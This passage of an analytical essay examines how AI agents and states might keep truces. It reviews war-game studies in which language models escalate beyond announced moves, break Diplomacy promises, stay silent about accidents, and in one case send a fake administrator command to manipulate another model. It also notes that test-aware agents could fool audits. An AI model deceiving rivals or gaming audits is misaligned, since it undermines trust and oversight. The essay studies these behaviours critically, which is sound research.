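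Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest handing power to a jointly built system in small steps. This helps for the same reason that a slow shift in strength does. In the power-shift example, A's chance of winning could fall from one-half to one-third in the second year without giving A a reason to attack. The parties would need to keep each transfer within a similar limit.

Giving power to a joint system is also safer than disarming in stages while the rival watches. In a long series of bilateral cuts, each side might cheat at the last step, when it has no further cooperation to lose. If the joint system already holds 99% of the power, a party that keeps the last 1% can't gain much. The most dangerous time is probably earlier, when the joint system is still weak and a hidden reserve could decide a war.

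### Removing the option to attack

The parties could also try to make an attack impossible, rather than just less attractive. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A state might build its AI systems without the abilities needed for a decisive attack, or make them refuse any order to carry one out. Patell and Guest see serious obstacles to both. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and an adversary would have trouble confirming that no secret system existed. A system that helped with ordinary science could also invent something that later worked as a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction.

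They also consider Eric Drexler's idea of active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The adversary would need to know that the restriction was real and that the state had few unrestricted weapons. The state might also fool the sensors with a staged attack to unlock its weapons, while the adversary might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be easier to implement, because a missile that switches itself off over the adversary's territory only needs to track its own location.

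A partial restriction on B's ability to attack may be enough. In the power-shift example, B has a 90% chance of winning from year two onward. If active shields reduced that to below two-thirds, peace could give A more than 4.5, and A would no longer need to strike first. Patell and Guest similarly argue that shields could help even without a complete guarantee, by making a first strike likely to fail.

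They discuss two ways to punish an attack automatically or through a third party:

- **Escrow.** A state places something valuable with an outsider and loses it if it attacks. It might keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that its deposit could stay there indefinitely. In the power-shift example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 2.1, or more than two years of everything A and B divide. A sufficiently powerful state might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack two targets at once.
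- **Automatic degradation.** A mechanism disables the state's own data centres, weapons or financial systems if it detects that the state has struck first. An adversary could try to set it off with false evidence. If officials could override it to prevent such mistakes, an aggressive government might do the same.

Patell and Guest consider these mechanisms very speculative and doubt that the United States would accept them today. They are more optimistic when an adversary isn't sure that an overwhelming advantage is possible, or that the United States would misuse it. Such an adversary may need only modest reassurance, and may need the restriction to last only until it catches up.

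If an inspector proves that a rival AI agent has a permanent goal of conquest, modest reassurance is no longer enough, because it sufficed only while the rival's goal was in doubt. Strong guarantees become less necessary if the inspector proves that the rival wants only a limited share.

### Credible threats

An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose two equally strong agents are dividing 10 units of resources, and each would lose 3 units by fighting a war for all 10. Each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 units from fighting, so both would rather split the resources evenly. If A threatens to fight unless it gets 7.5 units, but hasn't bound itself to do so, B can ignore the threat because A would rather take 5 than fight.

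If A can prove that it will attack unless B meets its demand, B can keep 2.5 by agreeing or expect 2 from fighting. B agrees, and A gets 50% more than an even split would give it. The more destructive the war, the more A can demand. If each side lost only 0.5 in a war, B could expect 4.5 from fighting, so A couldn't take more than 5.5.

If both agents commit to demanding 7.5, they fight and each can expect only 2. B could protect itself by proving in advance that it never gives in to threats, because A would then gain nothing by making one. But this works only if A sees B's commitment before making its own.

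Leskelä expects victims to refuse to help verify threats. She compares an AI extortionist to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She notes that an agent could still bind itself to a threat its victim refuses to examine, though she thinks doing so would be unwise. She also suggests that an arbitrator could refuse to certify commitments meant for extortion.

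Rivals that exchange code to keep a truce would weaken the protection she describes. B would already be inspecting A's decisions for signs of an attack, so it could hardly avoid seeing a threat. The parties could limit inspection to tests, approved in advance, of whether an agent will keep the truce. Each side would learn less, but it would be harder to deliver a threat through inspection.

The ability to make binding commitments can also invite coercion. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States could make credible commitments about its use of AI, adversaries might try to coerce it into accepting unreasonable ones. Similarly, if an AI agent could permanently rewrite its own goal, a stronger rival might threaten it until it adopted a goal of obedience. The agent would then not want to change back after the threat had passed.

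## How present AI models behave in crises and games of trust

Nobody has verified the goals of today's AI models or shown that those goals are stable, so experiments on these models can't test how agents with verifiable, stable goals would behave. The experiments show what models do by default, when rivals can neither inspect their goals nor bind them to an agreement. The first truces between AI agents may have to rely on that default behaviour. All the models tested now have successors, which may behave differently.

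### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, with a nuclear strike on a military target at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then announced what it would do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

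Payne counted an action as matching if it fell within 50 points of the announcement. GPT-5.2 matched in 75.3% of turns, Claude in 71.7% and Gemini in 50.0%. When Claude's action didn't match, it was usually more aggressive than announced, while GPT-5.2's was usually milder.

Claude's record also varied with how far up the ladder it went:

| Level of Claude's action | As announced | Milder | More aggressive |
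|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust with honest signals at low stakes and exploiting it at high stakes. If he is right, this is a clear example of the good conduct before the stakes rise that Leskelä warns about. A rival that judged Claude by its minor moves would have expected it to exceed its announcements 3% of the time. Claude's rivals could see its last five announcements and actions, but Payne says they still failed to adapt.

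### Could the design have produced the pattern?

Part of the pattern may come from how Payne sorted the turns. He describes the figures as shares of Claude's low-level and high-level actions, so he seems to have grouped the turns by what Claude did rather than what it announced. Suppose a model announces a border skirmish in each of 100 turns, then carries out the skirmish in 80 of them and uses nuclear weapons in the other 20. Grouped by action, all its low-level actions match its announcements and all its high-level actions exceed them. The model would seem honest about small actions and deceptive about large ones, even though it was equally likely to break its word in every turn.

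A truce partner needs to know how often a model attacks after announcing restraint, but Payne doesn't report this. The nearest figure is that Claude exceeded what it had announced by at least 50 points in 17.8% of all turns.

The 50-point rule may also exaggerate the contrast. Low on the ladder, most options are 10 points apart, so a model could announce artillery exchanges (60), start an all-out conventional war (100) and still count as honest. Higher up, most options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step beyond an announcement usually counts as a mismatch.

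Some of the mismatches between signal and action may have been accidents, because the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to imitate the confusion of war. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of nuclear strikes (725) and chose it, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne's account of that turn lists a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000.

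The rules gave the models little reason to make peace. The side with the more aggressive action took territory from the other, so a truce could benefit both only by sparing their forces. The instructions also described restraint as dangerous. In one scenario, allies would defect if a leader backed down, and in another, the side that struck first would probably survive while the other faced annihilation. It is therefore unsurprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which included proposing a ceasefire.

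Finally, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so a false announcement couldn't mislead the rival that turn. It could help only by shaping what the rival expected later. In the passage Payne quotes to show Claude's strategy, Claude attributes its escalation to its "catastrophic" military position and doesn't mention exploiting earlier trust. The 84% and 60% figures are therefore weak evidence that Claude planned to deceive. They do show that a model with a good record on minor moves can still often escalate beyond what it announced.

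### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2's behavior is a more convincing reason to be wary of relying on a good record. In games without a deadline, it usually showed restraint and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Twice, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

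Payne suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that gives way when defeat is near. But the model may have had the same goal throughout. If the side with more territory on the last turn wins everything, a losing side gains nothing by holding back. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. In either case, a rival that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged it. Parties to a truce with a fixed end date could misjudge each other in the same way.

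The accidents matter for truces too, because Fortna found that lasting ceasefires need ways to stop accidents from growing into wars. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. Each affected model received a notice that its action was unintended and a prompt to consider telling its rival, but none ever did. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. A model could gain in this contest by leaving its rival unsure, but two parties trying to keep a truce would both lose from that uncertainty. They could require each other to report accidents, and an agent would find it harder to stay silent about one if its rival could inspect its records.

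### Promises in negotiation games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models publicly announced their moves in a range of games before acting. On average, they departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time, and most models did so 54% to 68% of the time. The results were almost the same for groups of three and groups of five. These figures count every departure, including any that helped the other players, which is possible in some games.

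Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, tests promises between rivals over a longer period. Seven players negotiate freely and then move at the same time, and no rule makes them keep their word. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises of four models that each played France in eight games. One instance of GPT-4o identified a promise in the negotiations, and another judged whether the model's next orders broke it. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise:

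| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The first column is the closest to a truce. All four models kept promises of restraint more often than promises of help, which fits the idea that a truce is easier to keep than an alliance. But this comparison partly measures competence. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a breach, and the models in their benchmark often gave invalid orders. An invalid order can break a promise to support an ally, but a player can keep a promise not to attack without giving a valid order.

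Even the best rate would make for a short truce. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash renewed a promise not to attack each turn and broke it with the same probability of 18.9% every time. The chance that the promise would survive five turns is

$$(1 - 0.189)^5 \approx 0.35$$

For Kimi-K2, the rate would be about 3%. These rates are rough estimates. Three GPT-4o judges agreed on 84% of the messages in a reliability check, so they may have mislabelled some messages as betrayals. The models also faced mostly small, weak opponents. Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weak opponents but was much more restrained against strong ones, so its rate might be lower against equally strong opponents.

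Agreements may restrain some models. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew, and it outscored Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points when players could negotiate, compared with 3.1 points when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies, though differences in negotiating skill could also explain the result.

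The same model can also become much more warlike under new instructions. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to urge constant attack, the share of Mistral Small's orders that left units in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. A rival's messages can influence it too. In another test, a model playing Turkey sent Mistral Small a fake command from an administrator. This improved Mistral Small's attitude towards Turkey about as often as the best ordinary method of persuasion did, but the improvement was more than twice as large.

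In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two models with limited information about each other, the players accepted only 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires and 1 of 14 proposed peace deals. But a win earned 3 points, while peace earned each side 1. If the loser got nothing, war produced 3 points in total and peace produced 2, and a model with more than a one-in-three chance of winning would score more on average by fighting on. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of how models would treat a truce that benefits both sides.

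### Which arrangements made models cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games in which both sides gain from cooperation. They told the models to maximise their own points. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering.

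When the models played once, with nothing to support cooperation, the newer ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, but here the newer models defected whether or not they reasoned first. The models were told to maximise their own points, which made defection the correct choice, so the result shows how they follow a selfish instruction but doesn't show how they would play without one.

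The researchers then added one arrangement at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round but see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose their move, according to a published plan that depends on who else has delegated.
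- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common:

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
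| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts did best at first, and the earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why they can be so effective. Suppose a contract requires a side that attacks alone to pay its victim 3. The attacker then gets 2 instead of 5, and the victim gets 3 instead of 0. Each side now does better by holding fire, whether the other holds fire (3 rather than 2) or attacks (3 rather than 1). Mutual attack was still an equilibrium when a penalty of 3 was added to each side's goals, but it no longer is when the attacker pays the 3 to the victim.

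However, the software in *CoopEval* made every payment automatically. The parties to a truce have no higher power to collect damages from an attacker, so the most effective arrangement would also be the hardest for them to copy. The closest they could come is to have an outsider hold valuables in escrow.

A mediator needs no payments. It could hold fire for both sides if both delegate to it, and attack on one side's behalf if only that side does. This gives each side the same reason to cooperate as a program that reads its rival's code. But the mediator would have to control both sides' weapons, and as with a jointly built system, either side could keep some hidden in reserve.

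The models were fairly good at drafting these agreements. Each proposed a mediator or contract, and the players then voted. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, including models that had drafted poor ones.

Repetition is the most relevant arrangement for a truce because it needs no third party. With the payoffs used here, a player that always cooperates with a cooperative partner expects 3/(1 − δ) points, where δ is the chance of another round. If one attack ends cooperation for good, an attacker expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating therefore earns at least as much when δ is at least 0.5, and the experiment set it well above that, at 0.8. Yet GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of two of the games.

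The scores in the last column are near-perfect because models that cooperated well earned more over many encounters and so became more common. This selection could improve the agents people choose for trade, but it is too slow to protect a truce that a single attack could end.

Reputation did surprisingly badly at getting models to cooperate. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and they did worse when they received more information. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that histories may be harder for models to interpret than contracts. It also warns that the ranking compares particular versions of each arrangement, and that a shared norm for judging past behaviour might make reputation work better. On present evidence, an agent could not count on its record of keeping truces with others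 to reassure a new rival.

### Comparisons with humans

A few studies compare models with humans directly. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, and that the models were significantly more aggressive. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. Tewolde and colleagues report that Fontana and colleagues (2025) found earlier models especially forgiving and slow to retaliate compared with humans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whether models are more or less peaceful than humans may therefore depend on the task, although the two studies also used different models.

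*CoopEval* has no human players, but Tewolde and colleagues compare its reputation result with a 2001 experiment. Humans in that experiment tended to give more when help passed between changing partners than when the same two people helped each other. The models did the opposite, but the games were different. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how humans and models negotiate in Diplomacy, not whether they keep their promises.

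None of these studies gives humans and models the same truce and counts how often each group breaks it. Comparing the existing figures would be misleading. The models in Diplomacy kept 51% to 81% of their promises not to attack, and states kept 50% to 75% of their alliance promises, depending on the study. But the models' promises were tested every turn, in a game where players expect betrayal, while most alliances go decades without being tested.

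A fair experiment would give pairs of humans and pairs of models the same game, in which the two sides together gain more from peace than from war. Each side would see the other's promise before moving, and the stakes would rise without warning. The pairs would play enough rounds for researchers to estimate a hazard rate for humans and for models, and the researchers would group the breaches by what each side had promised.

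## Adding up the causes: a worked comparison

A simple model can show how much each cause of a broken truce matters compared with the others. All the inputs are invented, so the results illustrate how the causes combine and are not forecasts.

Suppose two states each change their supporting coalition at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each change has a 10% chance of ending the truce. Coalition changes then add 0.01 a year to the hazard for each state, or 0.02 in total. Misjudgement adds 0.01, and power shifts that make betrayal advantageous add another 0.01. Two AI agents face the same power shifts, but they can check each other so well that misjudgement adds only 0.001. The model excludes goal drift on both sides.

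| Hazard per year | Two states | Two AI agents, never replaced | Two AI agents, both replaced every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of ruler or system | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Misjudgement | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Power shifts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **0.04** | **0.011** | **0.051** |
| **Chance of lasting 30 years** | **30%** | **72%** | **22%** |

The last column assumes that each replacement has a 2% chance of ending the truce. That is a fifth of the risk from a new coalition, but replacements happen ten times as often, so the agents do worse than the states.

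If q is the chance that one replacement ends the truce, the agents break even with the states when

$$0.011 + 2q = 0.04, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.0145$$

or 1.45%. Slower replacement raises this limit in proportion. It is about 1.7% if each side replaces its system every 14 months, and about 7% if each does so every five years.

The figure of 0.001 for misjudgement favours the agents. If both run monthly checks and attack after a single failed one, the figure holds only if no more than about 1 check in 24,000 gives a false alarm. At 1 in 800, false alarms would add 0.03 a year, and even agents whose goals never changed would do no better than the states.

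Power shifts make up ten-elevenths of the hazard for the unchanging agents. Eliminating misjudgement would raise the chance that their truce lasts 30 years only from 72% to 74%, while halving the risk from power shifts would raise it to 84%.

The model is probably unfair to the states in assuming that a new coalition can only harm a truce. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) found that a rivalry between states is much more likely to end when the groups that keep a leader in office change. Suppose each change of coalition also has a 10% chance of ending the rivalry for good, after which neither side wants to attack. The states' chance of 30 years without a breach then rises from 30% to 44%. After about a century, the states and the unchanging agents each have a 33% chance of having kept the truce. Beyond that the states do better, because a third of their rivalries end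 before the truce breaks, while the agents always risk a breach. Replacing an AI system could also end a rivalry, if the new system no longer wanted what the rival had.

Real data could replace some of the invented inputs. Leeds and Mattes built a dataset on changes in leaders' supporting coalitions, described in Rice University's *New data provides scholars insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year* counts these changes for each country and year, which would replace the invented rate of 0.1. Nobody has comparable data on how often a new AI system abandons a truce.

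### A risk that jumps

A constant yearly rate of attack may describe AI agents badly, because an agent that has a fixed goal and calculates carefully has almost no reason to attack until some threshold is crossed, and then has a strong reason to.

The agent in the earlier example gets 40% of all resources from a truce, values resources linearly and would fight for the 90% that survived a war. It attacks when 0.9 times its chance of winning exceeds 0.4, which means a chance above 44.4%. If its chance is 30% today and rises by one percentage point a year, war is worth 0.396 to it after 14 years, and it keeps the truce. After 15 years war is worth 0.405, and it attacks. A rival that estimated the hazard from the first 14 years would have put it at zero.

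Many people who disagree about the odds and the stakes take part in a state's decisions, which presumably makes its response more gradual. Current AI models can change their behavior abruptly. In Payne's nuclear crisis games, GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation ladder was 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 (beyond an open threat of strategic strikes) with one. Claude's was about 850 in both cases. The models' weights were the same throughout, but the scenarios differed.

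Verifiable goals help here because a rival that knows the threshold can anticipate the danger. The rival could give the agent a slightly larger share each year, adding 0.9 percentage points for each point the agent's chance of winning rises. But if that chance jumped from 30% to 90% overnight, the agent would demand 81%, and a rival that foresaw this might strike first, as in the power-shift example.

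### Copies that cross together

Suppose the same AI system represents one side in each of ten truces, and each truce has a 72% chance of lasting 30 years. On average 2.8 of them will break, whether or not the copies behave alike. But the pattern is very different:

| | All ten truces hold | All ten break |
|---|---|---|
| Each truce breaks independently | 4% | under 0.001% |
| All copies cross the threshold together | 72% | 28% |

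Copies that act alike are better if a single war would be a catastrophe, since there is a good chance of no war at all. But they are much worse if the world could survive one or two wars but not ten at once.

The two parties to a truce would not usually cross this threshold together, because one side's chance of winning falls as the other's rises. They could if a new weapon gave a large advantage to whichever side struck first. The same weapon might bring every other copy to its threshold in the same week.

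*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, cites a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan showing that when many institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. Buying systems from different developers may reduce this correlation less than expected. Earlier work discussed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models built from the same components are more likely to give correlated outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even models from different providers give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. These are mistakes on test questions, and nobody knows whether decisions to attack would be equally correlated.

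Correlation also weakens the evidence from truces that hold. If every copy responds to the same threshold, ten truces that each last ten years may amount to one ten-year test rather than a century of experience.

### Why the observed risk can fall

Werner and Fortna found that the risk of renewed war falls over time, but some or all of that fall could occur because fragile truces break early and the sturdy ones remain.

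Suppose half of all truces have a hazard of 0.1% a year and half have 10%, and neither figure ever changes. The average hazard among the survivors is then:

| Years since the truces began | Share of survivors that are fragile | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.78% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.30% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.58% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.17% |

The observed risk falls by almost 90% over 30 years, although no individual truce has become safer. A fragile truce that has survived for 30 years by luck still has a 10% risk of failing in its next year.

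In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, Proschan (2000) found this problem in data on air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airliners. The pooled data suggested that failures became rarer with time, but each plane's failure rate was constant.

The pooled hazard can fall while the hazard for some members of the group is rising. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes a population in which one subgroup has a high constant hazard and the other a low but rising one. The overall hazard falls while the first subgroup dies out, then climbs, so anyone who stopped watching early would see only the fall. Finkelstein and Cha (2025), in *Heterogeneity in populations and the paradoxes of survival*, report that the observed rate also bends downwards when each member's hazard jumps up at random times. An AI truce could have this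 kind of hazard if every breakthrough by one side made the truce more likely to break down.

In *Temporal Dynamics and Heterogeneity in the Quantitative Study of International Conflict*, Box-Steffensmeier, Reiter and Zorn recommend statistical models that allow for hidden differences between pairs of states, some of which, such as Surinam and Malaysia, will practically never fight. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* similarly uses statistics to separate democracies that survive because they are secure from those that survive only because circumstances have been favourable.

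### Running the same truce twice

AI agents allow a more direct test than historical truces such as the Korean armistice, because researchers can run the agents repeatedly from the same starting point.

The idea comes from a dispute about how AI agents fail at long tasks. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a human. He later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind that conclusion can't support it. If tasks differ in difficulty, the same success curve could come from failure rates that stay constant within each task, or even rise.

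Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. With the mixture of truces above, a truce picked at random has a 51% chance of lasting 30 years. If researchers could run each truce twice, both runs would last 30 years in 47% of cases. If all the truces were equally fragile, the figure would be 26%, so researchers could tell from the higher figure that the truces differ.

The same test shows whether individual truces become safer or more dangerous with age. In this mixture, the chance that a single run lasts 60 years is 47%, the same as the chance that two runs last 30 years each. The two chances are equal whenever each truce has a constant hazard of its own. A single 60-year run would be more likely than two 30-year runs if individual truces became safer with age, and less likely if they became more dangerous.

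Zhao applied the method to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results were evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and completing a task is very different from keeping a truce. A simulated truce would also be informative only if the agents behaved as they would in a real one.

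### What could make a single truce safer

Time alone may do little to reduce the risk of renewed war. In *Post-Conflict Risks* (2006), Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom studied 68 periods of peace after civil wars, 31 of which ended in renewed war. They estimated the risk of relapse at 23% over the first four years, and at 17% over the next six if the first four were peaceful. The annual risk therefore fell from about 6.5% to 3.1%, but the fall was not statistically significant. They concluded that no part of the first decade is safe.

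Other factors mattered more. For a country with a 40% risk of relapse within ten years, either twice the income or twice the spending on UN peacekeepers was associated with a risk of 31%. Faster economic growth also reduced the risk, but elections had no systematic effect.

An AI agent could come to depend on its rival, though it doesn't get richer in the way a war-torn country does. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues explain that trade between two states might do more for peace the longer it lasts, because more groups acquire a stake in it. With each year, two agents that relied on each other's chips or power stations would similarly have more to lose by fighting, unless one of them learned to make its own.

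Repair also reduces the risk. Suppose a truce has two independent safeguards, each of which fails silently at a rate of 5% a year, and the truce breaks only when both have failed. The yearly risk of a breach starts near zero and rises as safeguards fail, and the chance of a breach within 30 years is 60%. If inspectors test both safeguards every year and repair any that have failed, that chance drops to about 7%. Two safeguards that ran on the same model might fail together, and the second would then add little protection.

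Human truces may become safer over time partly because a society can lose interest in an old territorial claim as the people who fought over it die. An agent with a stable goal would want the territory as much after 300 years as on the first day, so its truce could become safer only if its circumstances changed.

The risks from different causes can also move in opposite directions. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) found that a democracy's risk of a military coup and its risk of a takeover by its own elected leaders change differently over time and depend on different factors. In an AI truce, false alarms might become rarer as engineers fixed sensors, while each new generation of systems made a surprise attack more tempting. If the total risk fell, the growing temptation to attack could go unnoticed for years.

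### Verification in place of a track record

AI agents have no long record of keeping truces. Showing with 95% confidence that their risk of a breach is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 combined years of truces without a breach, such as 100 independent truces lasting 30 years each.

Engineers who certify safety-critical software face a similar shortage of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a theory in which careful checking justifies some probability P that the software contains no faults at all. If faulty software fails with probability p each time it is used, the chance of surviving n uses is

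$$P + (1 - P)(1 - p)^n$$

Suppose there is a 90% probability that an agent's decision procedure would never break a truce, and that otherwise the agent breaks it with probability 10% a year. The truce then has just over a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, and still a 90% chance of lasting a thousand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the same pattern in software, where confidence in a very long future without failure shrinks to the probability that there is no fault. Successful verification could therefore justify more confidence in a truce than any track record of ordinary length could.

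Current audits can't support a P of 0.9, but it is possible to work out how much of a track record they replace. Return to the mixture of truces with hazards of 0.1% and 10%. Each peaceful year makes it somewhat more likely that a given truce is one of the sturdy ones, and so does passing an audit that catches some of the fragile ones and never flags a sturdy one:

| Share of fragile truces the audit catches | Years of peace that give the same reassurance |
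|---|---|
| 22.2% (average on the hardest *AuditBench* models) | 2.5 |
| 58% (best *AuditBench* tool) | 9 |
| 90% | 23 |
| 99% | 47 |

Even a mediocre audit gives as much evidence as several years of good behaviour in this example. Its advantage grows if the danger arises only beyond a threshold, because peaceful years then provide almost no evidence and an audit may be the only source of it. But the audit would have to predict what the agent does beyond the threshold.

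Repeating the audit doesn't help if every attempt misses the same agents. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who isn't sure that tests are independent. As the software passes more tests, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. Roughly, this is because an enormous run of perfect results starts to suggest that all the tests are effectively the same test. An agent that could recognise tests would produce a run like this.

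A long clean record can never undermine the assessor's confidence if the system might be perfect, because a lack of faults would explain the record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that is simple enough to be free of faults. There is little basis for assuming that a large neural network might be perfect, but there might be more for a small, frozen program that held a veto over every attack.
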